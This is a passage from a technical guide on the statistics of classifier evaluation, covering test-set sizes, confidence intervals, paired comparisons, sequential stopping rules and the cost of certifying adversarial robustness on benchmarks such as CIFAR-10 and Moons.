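P(|test score − p| ≥ m) ≤ 2e^(−2nm²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives n = ln(40)/(2m²), or about 1.844/m². A one-point margin takes 18,444 points and a five-point margin 738.

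This generality requires a larger test set. For a one-point margin, Hoeffding's bound requires 1.9 times as many test points as the normal formula at a score of 50%, 5.3 times as many at 90% and 49 times as many at 99%. The ratio grows because the bound doesn't account for how little the results vary when nearly every point passes. André and colleagues saw the same effect in segmentation, where Hoeffding intervals were typically more than three times as wide as standard ones. The empirical Bernstein interval, which uses the observed variance, was still more than twice as wide as the standard interval at 2,000 images.

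For one pass/fail score, the Clopper-Pearson interval also guarantees its coverage, and it needs only about 9,700 points for a one-point margin at 50%. Hoeffding's bound is more useful when a developer tests several classifiers on the same points and wants to report the best. For K classifiers, the probability that any score differs from its population score by m or more is at most 2Ke^(−2nm²). With ten classifiers, about 30,000 points are enough to put all the scores, including the best one, within one point of their population scores at 95% confidence.

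### When nothing fails

Suppose that no test point fails, and let f be the failure rate in the population. All n points pass with probability (1 − f)^n, so the largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result satisfies

(1 − f)^n = 0.05.

For small f, the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f, and the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. The upper limit is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 100 passes in a row, the failure rate is at most about 3% at 95% confidence. With five points the shortcut gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%. (The limit is lower than the Clopper-Pearson interval's 52% because it puts the whole 5% at one end.)

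Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 test points with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. A classifier that meets the requirement can still fail the test. For example, one that fails on 0.5% of inputs meets the 1% requirement but has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 points. Allowing one failure raises the required number of points from 299 to 473.

The rule also applies when no image is certified. Melis and colleagues list the certified accuracy of their adversarially trained teachers as approximately zero, because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a certified accuracy of up to 26%. De Palma's certified accuracy of 1.2% on 500 images, for a similar teacher, is much stronger evidence that such networks are hard to certify.

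### Rare errors

For a very accurate classifier, a margin in percentage points can be misleading. At an accuracy of 99%, 380 points give a margin of one point, but the error rate could then be anything from almost zero to 2%. A developer who cares about errors needs a margin that is a fraction r of the error rate e. Substituting m = re into the formula gives

n = 1.96² × (1 − e)/(r²e).

A relative margin of 20% requires 864 test points at an error rate of 10%, 9,508 at 1% and 95,944 at 0.1%. The expected number of errors is between 86 and 96 in each case. When errors are rare, the standard deviation of their count is close to the square root of the count, so a count of 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10%, regardless of the number of correct answers.

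Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998), in *What Size Test Set Gives Good Error Rate Estimates?*, turned this into a rule for handwriting recognition that calls for about 100/e test points, where e is the error rate. An error rate of 1% requires 10,000 independent characters. They calculated that with that many, the true error rate is at most 1.25 times the observed one at 95% confidence. The Moons network with an error rate of 8.77% would need about 1,140 points under this rule.

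### Classes and subgroups

The score for a small group within the test set is less precise than the overall score because it is based on fewer points. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 3,457 test points contains about 69 of its members. At a score of 90%, the margin is one percentage point for the whole population and 7.1 percentage points for the group. Reducing the group's margin to 5 percentage points requires 138 of its members, or a random sample of about 6,900 test points.

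It is usually cheaper to collect extra points from the small group. The overall score must then weight each group's score by its share of the population, w, and its standard error is

√(Σ w² × p(1 − p)/n),

where p and n are the score and number of points for each group. Without the weights, the extra points would distort the overall score.

Standard test sets can have few images per class. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, or 1,000 per class, so a class with a certified accuracy of 64.6% has a margin of 3 points. De Palma also used TinyImageNet, which has 10,000 evaluation images in 200 classes, or 50 per class. At the 27.6% certified accuracy of De Palma's networks, the margin for one class is about 12 points.

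Small classes also affect summary scores that weight every class equally, such as balanced accuracy, the average of the class accuracies. André and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals reached 94% coverage with about 50 images for ordinary accuracy, but needed three times as many for balanced accuracy.

The more groups you check, the more likely it is that at least one interval misses its population score. If ten independent groups each have a 95% interval, all ten intervals contain their population scores only 60% of the time. The Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends for sets of simultaneous intervals, raises each interval's confidence level to 99.5%. Each group then needs about twice as many points to keep its original margin.

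### Related points

All these sizes assume independent points. If the points come in groups of k, such as frames from one video or scans of one patient, and results within a group have correlation r, the variance of the test score is 1 + (k − 1)r times as large. This factor is called the design effect. It arises because the sum of a group's results has variance kv + k(k − 1)rv instead of kv, where v is the variance of a single result.

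To plan a test, a developer multiplies the number of independent points needed by the design effect, which is calculated from a correlation estimated in a pilot test. The table shows the results for a margin of five percentage points, a score of 90% and a correlation of 0.3.

| Images per patient | Design effect | Images needed | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 138 | 138 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 221 | 74 |
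| 10 | 3.7 | 512 | 52 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 4,246 | 43 |

Extra images beyond a few per patient help very little. Even with unlimited images per patient, the test would still need 42 patients. For the same reason, 10,000 frames from 20 videos are worth only about 66 independent frames at this correlation.

An experiment by Varoquaux shows how misleading accuracy can be when test points are related. The data were brain scans of one person looking at faces or places, and Varoquaux swapped the labels in every second session so that no method should do better than 50%. Almost 50 standard analysis pipelines scored between 44% and 52% on all twelve sessions, but scores reached 71% on subsets of four sessions. With 100 independent test points, the standard error would be 5 percentage points, so 71% would be more than four standard errors above 50%. Varoquaux suggests that strong correlation between the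 scans, and changes over time such as lapses in attention, may explain the high scores.

### Comparing two classifiers

When two classifiers run on the same test points, hard points tend to hurt both, and much of the chance error cancels out. Only the points on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. Let b be the number of points that only the first classifier passes and c the number that only the second passes. If the two are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test therefore calculates

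(b − c)²/(b + c)

and treats the difference as significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. When disagreements are few, the binomial distribution with a probability of one half gives a more accurate p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven between equally good classifiers. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version for tests of 15 to 100 points. It counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, which makes the test less conservative.

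For planning, let d be the expected difference between the scores and D the share of points on which the classifiers disagree. A power of 80% takes about

n = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²)]²/d²

shared points. Take the two Moons networks with certified accuracies of 80.06% and 84.24%, a difference of 4.18 points. Zhang and Sun do not report how often the networks disagree, so suppose it is 8% of points. The formula gives 357 points. If each network had its own test set, each set would need about 1,310.

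Suppose the test on 357 points goes roughly as expected: the better network alone certifies 22 of them, and the other alone certifies 7. McNemar's statistic is 15²/29 = 7.8, and the mid-p value is 0.005. If the better network certifies 301 points in total and the other 286, an analyst who had only these totals and treated them as results from separate test sets would get a p-value of 0.14. The two Wilson intervals, 80.2% to 87.7% and 75.7% to 83.9%, overlap, but Arawjo warns that checking error bars for overlap does not show which system is better.

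An interval for the difference is more informative than a p-value. For paired results, Arawjo chooses the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one to b and c and two to n before applying the usual normal formula. Here it runs from 1.2 to 7.2 percentage points.

### A gap of 48 images

Rankings on published leaderboards often depend on much smaller differences. In February 2026, De Palma reported a certified accuracy of 64.60% for CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 2 of its 255 steps. In June, Melis and colleagues reported 65.08% for AD-CERT, 0.48 percentage points higher.

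| Certified accuracy at radius 2/255 | AD-CERT | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| Each method's own paper, one training run | 65.08% | 64.60% |
| De Palma, mean of six training runs | – | 64.43% ± 0.24 |
| Rerun by Melis and colleagues in one shared setup | 65.20% | 59.80% |

De Palma used the original 10,000 test images. Melis and colleagues certified on "the validation sets", which for CIFAR-10 usually means the same 10,000 images. If so, the gap of 0.48 points is 48 images. Each score has a standard error of about 0.48 points, so if the two sets of images were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.68 points, and chance could easily produce a gap this size.

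On shared images, the answer depends on how often the two networks disagree. A gap of 48 is significant under McNemar's test only if they disagree on fewer than 600 of the 10,000 images. Counting the disagreements requires the results for each image, not just the two scores. If the networks disagree on 10% of images, detecting a true difference of 0.48 points with 80% power would take about 34,000 images.

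Training is a second source of chance error. De Palma trained CC-Dist six times, and the published 64.60% came from the first run. The ± 0.24 is a 95% interval for the mean over training runs, calculated from the spread of the six scores. It doesn't cover the choice of images, because all six networks were tested on the same ones. If those 10,000 images are slightly easier than average, all six scores go up together, which makes the mean too high without changing the spread or the width of the interval.

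More training runs would not solve this. If every run certified exactly the same images, the interval over the six runs would have zero width, but the mean would still have a standard error of 0.48 points from the choice of images. At the other extreme, if no image were easier to certify than any other, averaging six runs would cut that standard error to 0.20. Real networks fall in between. Combining the published margin of ± 0.24 with the largest possible margin from the choice of images, ± 0.94, gives about ± 0.97, four times the published margin.

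For a comparison on these particular images, the relevant variation is between runs. De Palma's interval implies that a seventh run of CC-Dist would score between 63.8% and 65.07% about 95% of the time. AD-CERT's 65.08% is just above that range, and it comes from a single run.

In the shared setup, the gap was much larger, at 5.4 points. A gap of 540 images would be significant even if the two networks disagreed on as many images as their scores allow, so the choice of images does not explain it. But CC-Dist scored 4.8 points lower in this setup than in De Palma's own experiment. Melis and colleagues ran it with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT and with a different teacher, and they acknowledge that further tuning might narrow the gap. They repeated the training with three random seeds only at the larger radius of 8/255, where AD-CERT averaged 35.78% and CC-Dist 34.68%.

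## Adding test points until the score settles

A developer can keep adding test points and watch the score, as Zhang and Sun did on Moons, instead of guessing a score and fixing the sample size in advance. It is hard to tell when the test score is close to the population score, because the curve of a running score flattens whether or not the two are close.

### Why every curve flattens

Let S be the score after n points, and let X be the result of the next point, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The new score is (nS + X)/(n + 1), so the change is

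(X − S)/(n + 1).

Both X and S lie between 0 and 1, so one new point can move the score by at most 1/(n + 1). The 1,000th point can move it by at most 0.1 percentage points and the 10,000th by at most 0.01. These limits apply whether the score is exactly right or 3 percentage points too high.

The steps also shrink faster than the error. A step has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/(n(n + 1))), and the standard error of the new score is √n times as large. The error is typically about 32 times the latest step at 1,000 points and about 100 times at 10,000. The axis of the Moons plot could mean either 5,800 or 268,000 points. The accuracy curve would look flat at both sizes, but its standard error would be 0.37 percentage points at the smaller size and 0.05 at the larger.

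### Small changes after doubling

A more careful developer might compare the score before and after doubling the test set. Let A be the score on the first n points, B the score on the next n, and v = p(1 − p). The combined score is (A + B)/2, so

change = (B − A)/2

remaining error = (A + B)/2 − p.

The scores A and B on the first and second halves are independent, and each has variance v/n. The change and the remaining error therefore both have variance v/(2n), so they are equally large on average. Their covariance is (Var B − Var A)/4, which is zero. A high B raises both quantities, but a high A raises the error and lowers the change, and the two effects cancel. On large test sets the two quantities are close to jointly normal, so having zero covariance makes them nearly independent. The size of the last change is then almost no evidence about the size of the remaining error.

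For a certified accuracy of 84.24%, the change in score when the test set doubles from 500 to 1,000 points has a standard deviation of 1.15 percentage points. If testing stops when the score changes by less than one percentage point, the chance of stopping is 61% using a normal curve and 59% counting whole test points. The standard error at 1,000 test points is also 1.15 percentage points, whether or not the rule was met. About 8% of the tests that stop have a score more than 2 percentage points from the population score, the same share as among the tests that continue.

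The rule is even less reliable on small test sets. Doubling the set from five test points to ten leaves the score unchanged 36% of the time, although the standard error with ten points is still 11.5 percentage points.

Waiting for several small changes in a row doesn't help. If 842 of 1,000 independent points pass, every order of those passes and failures is equally likely, whatever p is. The path of the curve therefore gives no information about p beyond the total numbers of passes and points.

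### Stopping at a favourable moment

An interval measures chance error, which a curve of the score does not, but an ordinary 95% interval has 95% coverage at one sample size chosen in advance. If the developer recalculates it after every batch, each recalculation is another chance for the interval to miss the true value, and stopping at the first favourable interval makes the reported result more likely to be favourable by chance.

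The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives the error rates that Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 for repeated looks at accumulating data. With equally spaced looks and no correction, a nominal 5% error rate rises to 14.2% after five looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. The rate grows slowly because consecutive looks share most of their data, but it approaches 100% as the number of looks increases.

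Suppose a network's certified accuracy is exactly 80%, and its developer will use it as soon as the interval lies entirely above 80%. Checking the interval once gives a false go-ahead about 2.5% of the time. Checking five times as test points are added gives at least one about 7% of the time, half of the 14.2%, because intervals entirely below 80% don't lead the developer to use the network. A developer who keeps adding test points and checking indefinitely is certain to get a false go-ahead eventually.

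Leaderboards have the same problem. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about the ranks in 30% to 51% of runs.

### Planned looks with a divided error budget

The simplest valid procedure is to choose the number of points in advance, test them all and calculate one interval. A developer who wants to be able to stop early can instead plan a few checks of the score and divide the allowed 5% error probability among them.

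Dividing the 5% error rate equally among ten looks, at 0.5% each, is valid but stricter than necessary, because errors at different looks overlap. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a more exact calculation, in which ten uncorrected looks raise the error rate from 5% to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. McPherson also insisted that researchers specify the number and timing of the looks beforehand.

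A design that uses the same threshold at every look is called a Pocock design, after the statistician Stuart Pocock. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) uses one to compare AI models, adding test data in equal batches. More looks let the test stop earlier but increase the number of points it needs if it runs to the end.

The O'Brien-Fleming design sets strict thresholds at the early looks and looser ones later. According to *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026), about 61% of published clinical trials with planned looks use thresholds of this kind. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) lists the thresholds for four looks and a total one-sided error of 2.5%. The table applies these thresholds to the requirement of 80% certified accuracy.

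| Look | Test points | Error threshold | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.003% | 92.3% |
| 2 | 340 | 0.21% | 86.2% |
| 3 | 510 | 0.97% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 680 | 2.15% | 83.1% |

The score needed at each look is 80% plus z × √(0.8 × 0.2/n), where z is the normal value for that look's threshold. The developer stops at the first look where the score is high enough. If the population score is 84.24%, about half of the tests stop by the third look. Allowing early stops raises the requirements only slightly. The score needed at 680 points is 83.1%, compared with 83.0% for a single look at that size, and the maximum size is 3% above the 660 points of the earlier plan.

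The better design depends on how hard each test point is to obtain. *Balancing Evidentiary Value* uses a measure that weighs evidence against sample size, and favours Pocock's design for animal experiments where every observation is hard to obtain. When points are easy to obtain, the smaller maximum sample size of O'Brien-Fleming usually matters more.

### Stopping at a chosen width

Sometimes the developer wants a certain precision and has no threshold to clear. In 1965 the statisticians Chow and Robbins published a procedure for this case. For a 95% interval with a margin of m, the developer adds points one at a time and stops at the first n for which

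n ≥ 1.96² × (p̂(1 − p̂) + 1/n)/m².

This is the planning formula with the current score p̂ in place of a guess. The added 1/n prevents the test from ending immediately when the first results are all passes. With a margin of one percentage point, even a model that passes every time must be tested on 196 points.

On Moons, with a certified accuracy of 84.24%, the rule stops after about 5,110 points, give or take 130. A developer who knew the score in advance would have planned for 5,100. Checking the score after every point does little harm here because the rule depends on the score only through p̂(1 − p̂), so the developer can't wait for a favourable result. The guarantee is approximate, since Chow and Robbins proved that the coverage approaches 95% as the margin shrinks towards zero. The guarantee doesn't apply if the developer also stops when the score looks good.

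### Intervals that hold at every sample size

A confidence sequence remains valid no matter when the developer stops adding test points. It is a series of intervals, one for each n, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain p. For ordinary intervals, the 95% applies to each n separately. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) attributes this difference to the placement of "for all n", which is inside the probability statement for a confidence sequence. If all the intervals contain p, so does the one at which the developer stops, whatever the reason for stopping.

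Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, explain the construction as a game. To test a candidate value p, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each test point. The gambler puts a share q of the money on a pass and the rest on a failure. The odds are fair if the candidate is right, so a pass multiplies the money by q/p and a failure multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The expected multiplier is then

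p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1.

By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with one unit and cannot gain on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the chance were higher, quitting on reaching 20 would give an expected fortune above one unit. The confidence sequence drops each candidate whose gambler has reached 20 units, so the chance that it ever drops the true p, at any sample size, is at most 5%.

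The best share q depends on the unknown pass rate, so the money can be spread evenly over all shares from 0 to 1. After s passes in n points, the average fortune is

∫₀¹ q^s (1 − q)^(n − s) dq / [p^s (1 − p)^(n − s)] = 1/[(n + 1) × P(s passes)],

where P(s passes) is the binomial probability under the candidate p. This gives a formula that anyone with a spreadsheet can use. **Keep every value of p for which**

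**P(s passes) > 0.05/(n + 1).**

In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) trace this kind of mixture for pass/fail data to Ville's 1939 work.

If all five points pass, the condition is p^5 > 0.05/6, so the interval runs from 38.4% to 100%. The next table shows what happens on Moons if the certified score starts at 100% and then stays as close as possible to 84.24%.

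| Test points | Passes | Wilson interval, one look | Confidence sequence, any number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 56.6% to 100% | 38.4% to 100% |
| 100 | 84 | 75.6% to 89.9% | 69.8% to 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 842 | 81.8% to 86.3% | 79.7% to 88.1% |
| 5,000 | 4,212 | 83.2% to 85.2% | 82.2% to 86.1% |
| 10,000 | 8,424 | 83.5% to 84.9% | 82.8% to 85.6% |

The confidence sequence is about 1.7 times as wide as the Wilson interval at 100 points and twice as wide at 10,000. An interval twice as wide needs roughly four times as many points to reach the same precision. For a margin of one percentage point, the confidence sequence needs about 21,400 points, compared with 5,100 for a test with one planned look.

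Tuning can recover part of this. Howard and colleagues show that tightening a confidence sequence around one sample size makes it looser at others. When the variance is known, their normal-mixture version is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary interval at the sample size it is tuned for, and about 1.8 times as wide when the sample is a hundred times larger. At a ratio of 1.5, a margin of one percentage point on Moons would take about 12,000 test points.

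Putting the observed variance into a formula that assumes a known variance can produce intervals that miss the true value too often. Howard and colleagues found this in simulated data where only 1% of results were ones. A classifier that passes 99% of its test points is the same case with passes and failures swapped.

Simpler formulas give wider margins. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses one to test explanations of how neural networks work internally. It allows an error probability of 0.05 × 6/(π²n²) at sample size n, so that the probabilities for all n add up to 5%, and puts each into Hoeffding's inequality. At 1,000 points the margin is 9.5 percentage points, compared with about 4.2 for the betting formula on Moons.

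### When the test points run out

Moons can supply unlimited new points, but most evaluations draw from a fixed pool. With a fixed pool, the curve always ends at the pool's score once every point is included, and that score can differ from the population score.

*CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, keeps these two errors apart. It reserves half of the 5% for the choice of points within the pool and the other half for the choice of the pool itself. The correction for the pool is

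√(ln(80)/(2N)),

where N is the size of the whole pool, however many points have been tested. For 10,000 images it is 1.5 percentage points in each direction, and no further testing within the pool reduces it.

*CELEUS* stops when its interval is 5 percentage points wide. It uses a smaller language model's predictions of the outcomes to help choose informative questions and to fill in for the untested ones. On a pool of 115,700 multiple-choice questions, it needed a median of 3,242, compared with 8,144 for a standard betting method with random draws. But in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) compared several ways of choosing questions and found that random draws sometimes beat the adaptive rules.

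Selecting test points can also break the interval's coverage guarantee. *CELEUS* includes a synthetic test of an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which divides the pool into groups as results arrive and then calculates intervals from the same results. When Cer-Eval stopped, its nominal 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the betting methods in the same test.

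### A complete stopping rule

For the certified accuracy of the Moons network, a valid rule could read as follows:

1. Fix the network, the radius of 0.15, and the verifier with its time limit.
2. Before testing, write down the target (a 95% confidence sequence no more than 4 percentage points wide), the maximum of 10,000 points and the random seed.
3. Draw new, independent points from the Moons distribution in batches of 100. Run the verifier on each one, and count a timeout as a failure.
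4. After each batch, apply the betting formula to all points so far, without discarding any.
5. Stop when the interval meets the target or the test reaches the maximum.
6. Report the passes, the number of points, the interval and the reason for stopping.

At a certified accuracy of 84.24%, this test ends after about 4,900 points. The maximum is high enough for any score, since even the worst case of 50% needs only about 9,200 points. The developer can also stop earlier for a reason that is not in the plan. For example, if the developer only needs to know whether the certified accuracy exceeds 80%, the interval is typically entirely above 80% after about 1,100 points, and it is still valid if the test stops then.

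This freedom justifies the extra test points when the result might influence the decision to stop. A developer who cares only about precision can use the Chow and Robbins rule, or a sample size fixed in advance, with about a quarter as many points.

### How to draw a useful convergence plot

A convergence plot is a poor measure of precision, but it can show whether something is wrong with the draws. If the points are independent and come from one distribution, the curve should fluctuate without a lasting trend. Suppose the network certifies 90% of the points on one moon and 78.5% on the other, and the test file lists all the points from the first moon before those from the second. The curve would flatten near 90% and then fall through the second half of the file. A verifier that starts timing out partway through the test would produce a similar curve.

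The best version of the plot shows about 20 curves, each from an independent set of random draws. On Moons, the heights of the curves at 1,000 points would have a standard deviation of about 1.15 percentage points, so the reader can see the standard error directly. The horizontal axis should be logarithmic and labelled with the actual numbers of points, so that readers don't have to guess the base.

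A developer with a single test set can shuffle the points into several orders and plot the score for each as points are added, but all the curves end at the same score because they contain the same points. For 1,000 points and a score of 84.24%, the standard deviation across the curves is 1.15 percentage points at the halfway mark and zero at the end, although the standard error of the final score is still 1.15 points. Shuffling therefore shows how much the order affects the score along the way, but not the sampling error that all the orders share.

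An ordinary 95% band is too narrow for a reader who scans the whole curve, for the same reason that it is too narrow for someone who checks the score repeatedly as points are added. The band around the main curve should therefore come from a confidence sequence calculated on the points in their original random order. Arawjo draws intervals as colour gradients because earlier research found that readers judge them more accurately than bar charts with error bars. Arawjo's package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 points, which is a sensible place to start the curve.

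## Certified accuracy when each check is expensive

A network can classify 10,000 images in minutes, but certifying them can take weeks, because a verifier may run for ten minutes on a single image without reaching an answer. Unfinished checks lower the certified accuracy, and many researchers certify only part of a test set to save time.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier's run on a test point can end in three ways. The verifier may prove that the classifier is right throughout the perturbation set, find an input in the set that the classifier gets wrong, or run out of time or memory, which leaves the point undecided. Only points with a proof count towards certified accuracy.

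Complete verifiers usually work by branch-and-bound. If a bound on the margin is too loose to settle the whole perturbation set, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. For example, interval arithmetic alone could not certify the toy network with the margin ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 0.8 at x = 0.5, because its lower bound over the whole set, from 0.35 to 0.65, was −0.1. Splitting the set at 0.5 gives two better bounds:

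from 0.35 to 0.5: 1.35 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.05

from 0.5 to 0.65: 1.5 − 0.65 − 0.8 = 0.05.

Both are above zero, so the point is robust. One split was enough here. Verifiers for larger networks usually split on whether the input to a particular ReLU is positive or negative, and each split can double the number of cases. Thirty splits can produce over a billion cases, which is why verifiers need a time limit.

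De Palma first ran two fast incomplete verifiers and an attack on each image, then gave branch-and-bound up to 600 seconds. An earlier study with a similar setup allowed 1,800 seconds. The score depends partly on this time limit, since a longer limit can only turn undecided images into proved or refuted ones.

Let c be the share of the population that the verifier proves and u the share that it leaves undecided. Then

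c ≤ robust accuracy ≤ c + u.

As the test set grows, the certified score converges to c, the share of points the verifier can prove robust. Suppose the verifier proves 64% of points robust, refutes 30% and leaves 6% undecided. Then c is 64%, although the robust accuracy could be as high as 70%. More test points reduce the chance error around 64%, but resolving the undecided points takes more time per point or a stronger verifier.

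The loss can be much larger than six points. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) applied three incomplete verifiers to the same MNIST network at a radius of 0.1. Each verifier replaces the exact network with a relaxation, a set of looser constraints that is easier to solve.

| Relaxation | Certified accuracy | Minutes per image |
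|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.31% | – |
| Second-order cone | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Semidefinite | 86.15% | 328.98 |

An attack found no error on 90% of the images, so the robust accuracy on them was between 86.15% and 90%. The linear verifier alone would have given a figure of 12%, and testing more images would not have brought it near 86%.

Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of images out of 130. If the test set had 130 images, the semidefinite verifier needed about 30 days of computing. Maleki and colleagues cut the time to 45 minutes per image with the same certified accuracy. They treated each wrong class separately and used the slow verifier only for classes that faster verifiers could not rule out.

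### Adding sampling error to the bracket

On any test set, the robust accuracy lies between the certified and attack-measured scores, but both scores vary with the choice of images. A range for the population's robust accuracy should therefore run from the lower end of the certified score's 95% interval to the upper end of the attack-measured score's 95% interval. The range misses only if one of these ends is wrong, which happens about 2.5% of the time for each, so it contains the population's robust accuracy at least about 95% of the time.

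Here are three examples, with Wilson intervals:

| Network | Images | Certified | Attack-measured | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maleki and colleagues, CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | 200 | 39.5% | 39.5% | 33.0% to 46.4% |
| Maleki and colleagues, MNIST, radius 0.15 | 300 | 8.0% | 32.0% | 5.4% to 37.5% |
| De Palma, CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | 10,000 | 64.60% | 70.71% | 63.7% to 71.6% |

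For the first network, the verifier certified every image that survived the attack, so the robust accuracy on those 200 images is exactly 39.5%. The remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the choice of images, and a larger test set would reduce it. The second network's range is 32 points wide, and 24 of those points come from images that neither the verifier nor the attack could settle. Testing a million images instead of 300 would therefore still leave the range about 24 points wide. A second verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran out of memory on this network.

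With 10,000 images, sampling adds less than one point to each end of the third range. The other 6.1 points come from 611 images that AutoAttack failed to break and the verifier did not certify. The verifier may have refuted some of them, because it sometimes finds an error that an attack missed. The two scores alone don't show how many were refuted and how many were left undecided. Publishing separate counts of proved, refuted and undecided images would lower the upper bound without any extra computation, since every refuted image is certainly not robust.

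### The cost of a full test set

If every image ran to a limit of 600 seconds, 10,000 images would take about 1,670 hours, or 69 days, on one machine. Most networks trained for certification are much quicker to check. De Palma estimates about 30 hours for CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, an average of 11 seconds per image. At that average, at most 183 of the 10,000 images could have used their full 600 seconds. The estimate for ImageNet64, a reduced-size version of the ImageNet photographs with 50,000 evaluation images, is 14 days.

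Adversarially trained networks come much closer to the worst case for verification time. AutoAttack found no error on 73.26% of CIFAR-10 images for De Palma's teacher at 2/255, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the 500 images it checked. If every image with neither a known error nor a certificate ran to the time limit, the 500 images would take about 60 hours and the full test set about 1,200 hours.

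A shorter time limit allows more images in the same time, but it changes what the score measures. Five hundred images at 600 seconds each have the same maximum running time as 5,000 images at 60 seconds each. At a certified accuracy of 64%, the larger sample cuts the standard error from 2.1 percentage points to 0.7. But if the shorter limit leaves another 3% of images undecided, the expected score falls by 3 points, and the total error is larger than with 500 images at the longer limit. The shorter limit makes sense only if it leaves few extra images undecided, which a developer can check by running a small random sample at both limits.

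### The first 500 images

De Palma's comparison of teachers and students used the first 500 test images of each benchmark, on which the students' certified accuracy was 32.6% for TinyImageNet and 5.6% for ImageNet64. In the main results, which cover all the images, the averages over six training runs were 27.61% and 14.12%.

Training variation doesn't explain these differences. The students in the 500-image comparison came from the first of the six runs, and an appendix gives that run's certified accuracy on the full sets. The next table compares the same networks on both sets of images.

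| Benchmark | First 500 images | All images | Gap | Standard error for 500 random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | 64.4% | 64.60% | −0.2 | 2.14 |
| CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | 35.8% | 35.52% | +0.3 | 2.14 |
| TinyImageNet, radius 1/255 | 32.6% | 27.88% | +4.7 | 2.01 |
| ImageNet64, radius 1/255 | 5.6% | 13.96% | −8.4 | 1.55 |

(Gaps and standard errors are in percentage points.)

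The CIFAR-10 gaps are tiny. The TinyImageNet gap is 2.4 standard errors, which a random sample would match or exceed about 2% of the time. This is only mildly suspicious, because the chance of at least one such gap among four benchmarks is roughly 8%. The ImageNet64 gap is 5.4 standard errors. A random sample of 500 would contain about 70 certifiable images on average, but the first 500 contained 28. The probability of 28 or fewer in a random sample is below one in ten million.

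Even without the appendix, the TinyImageNet comparison shows that the student's attack-measured and certified accuracies were computed on different images. It lists them as 32.30% and 32.6%, but certified accuracy cannot exceed attack-measured accuracy on the same images. A footnote confirms that only the certified column is limited to the first 500 images.

The first 500 images are selected by their position in a file, but the formula for the standard error assumes a random draw. De Palma doesn't describe the order of the images. One plausible explanation is that the files for the two larger benchmarks are sorted by class. Both have 50 evaluation images per class, so the first 500 would cover just ten classes, out of 200 for TinyImageNet and 1,000 for ImageNet64. If those ten classes were hard to certify, the score would be low even if the images were typical of their classes.

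Suppose certified accuracy on ImageNet64 varies between classes with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Results on two images of the same class then have a correlation of 0.12, and with 50 images per class the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.12, or 6.9, which is called the design effect. The 500 images would give about as much precision as 73 independent ones. The standard error would be 4.1 points instead of 1.55, and a gap of 8.4 points would be only about two standard errors.

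The first 500 images are still adequate for De Palma's comparison of the student with the teacher, because both were evaluated on the same images. On ImageNet64, the student's certified accuracy on these images was 5.6% and the teacher's was 0%. But 5.6% is a poor estimate of the student's certified accuracy on the whole benchmark. De Palma's runtime estimates have the same weakness because they extrapolate from the first 500 images. A random sample of the same size, drawn with a published seed, would have avoided the problem and required no more computation to verify.

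Melis and colleagues estimated the near-zero certified accuracy of their own teachers from an even smaller sample, the first ten images. Such networks can have certified accuracy well above zero, as De Palma's TinyImageNet teacher did, with 17.4% on 500 images. A network with that certified accuracy would fail on all ten images in a random sample 15% of the time.

The two groups trained their teachers separately and used different verifiers, so the certified accuracy of Melis and colleagues' teachers may be close to zero. Ten images are too few to establish this, especially if they all come from one class. To put the certified accuracy below 1%, 299 randomly chosen images would all have to fail, and checking them at 1,000 seconds each would take up to 83 hours per teacher.

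### Attacking every image and verifying a random few

A developer who can't afford to verify every image can usually afford to attack every image. No verifier can certify an image on which the attack finds an error, so the certified accuracy c is exactly

c = a × q,

where a is the share of images that survive the attack and q is the share of survivors that the verifier proves. The developer can measure a on the whole test set and estimate q from a random subset:

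1. Attack all N images and list the survivors.
2. Draw some of the survivors at random, with a recorded seed.
3. Run the verifier on these, counting undecided images as failures.
4. Multiply the share proved by the share of all N images that survived.

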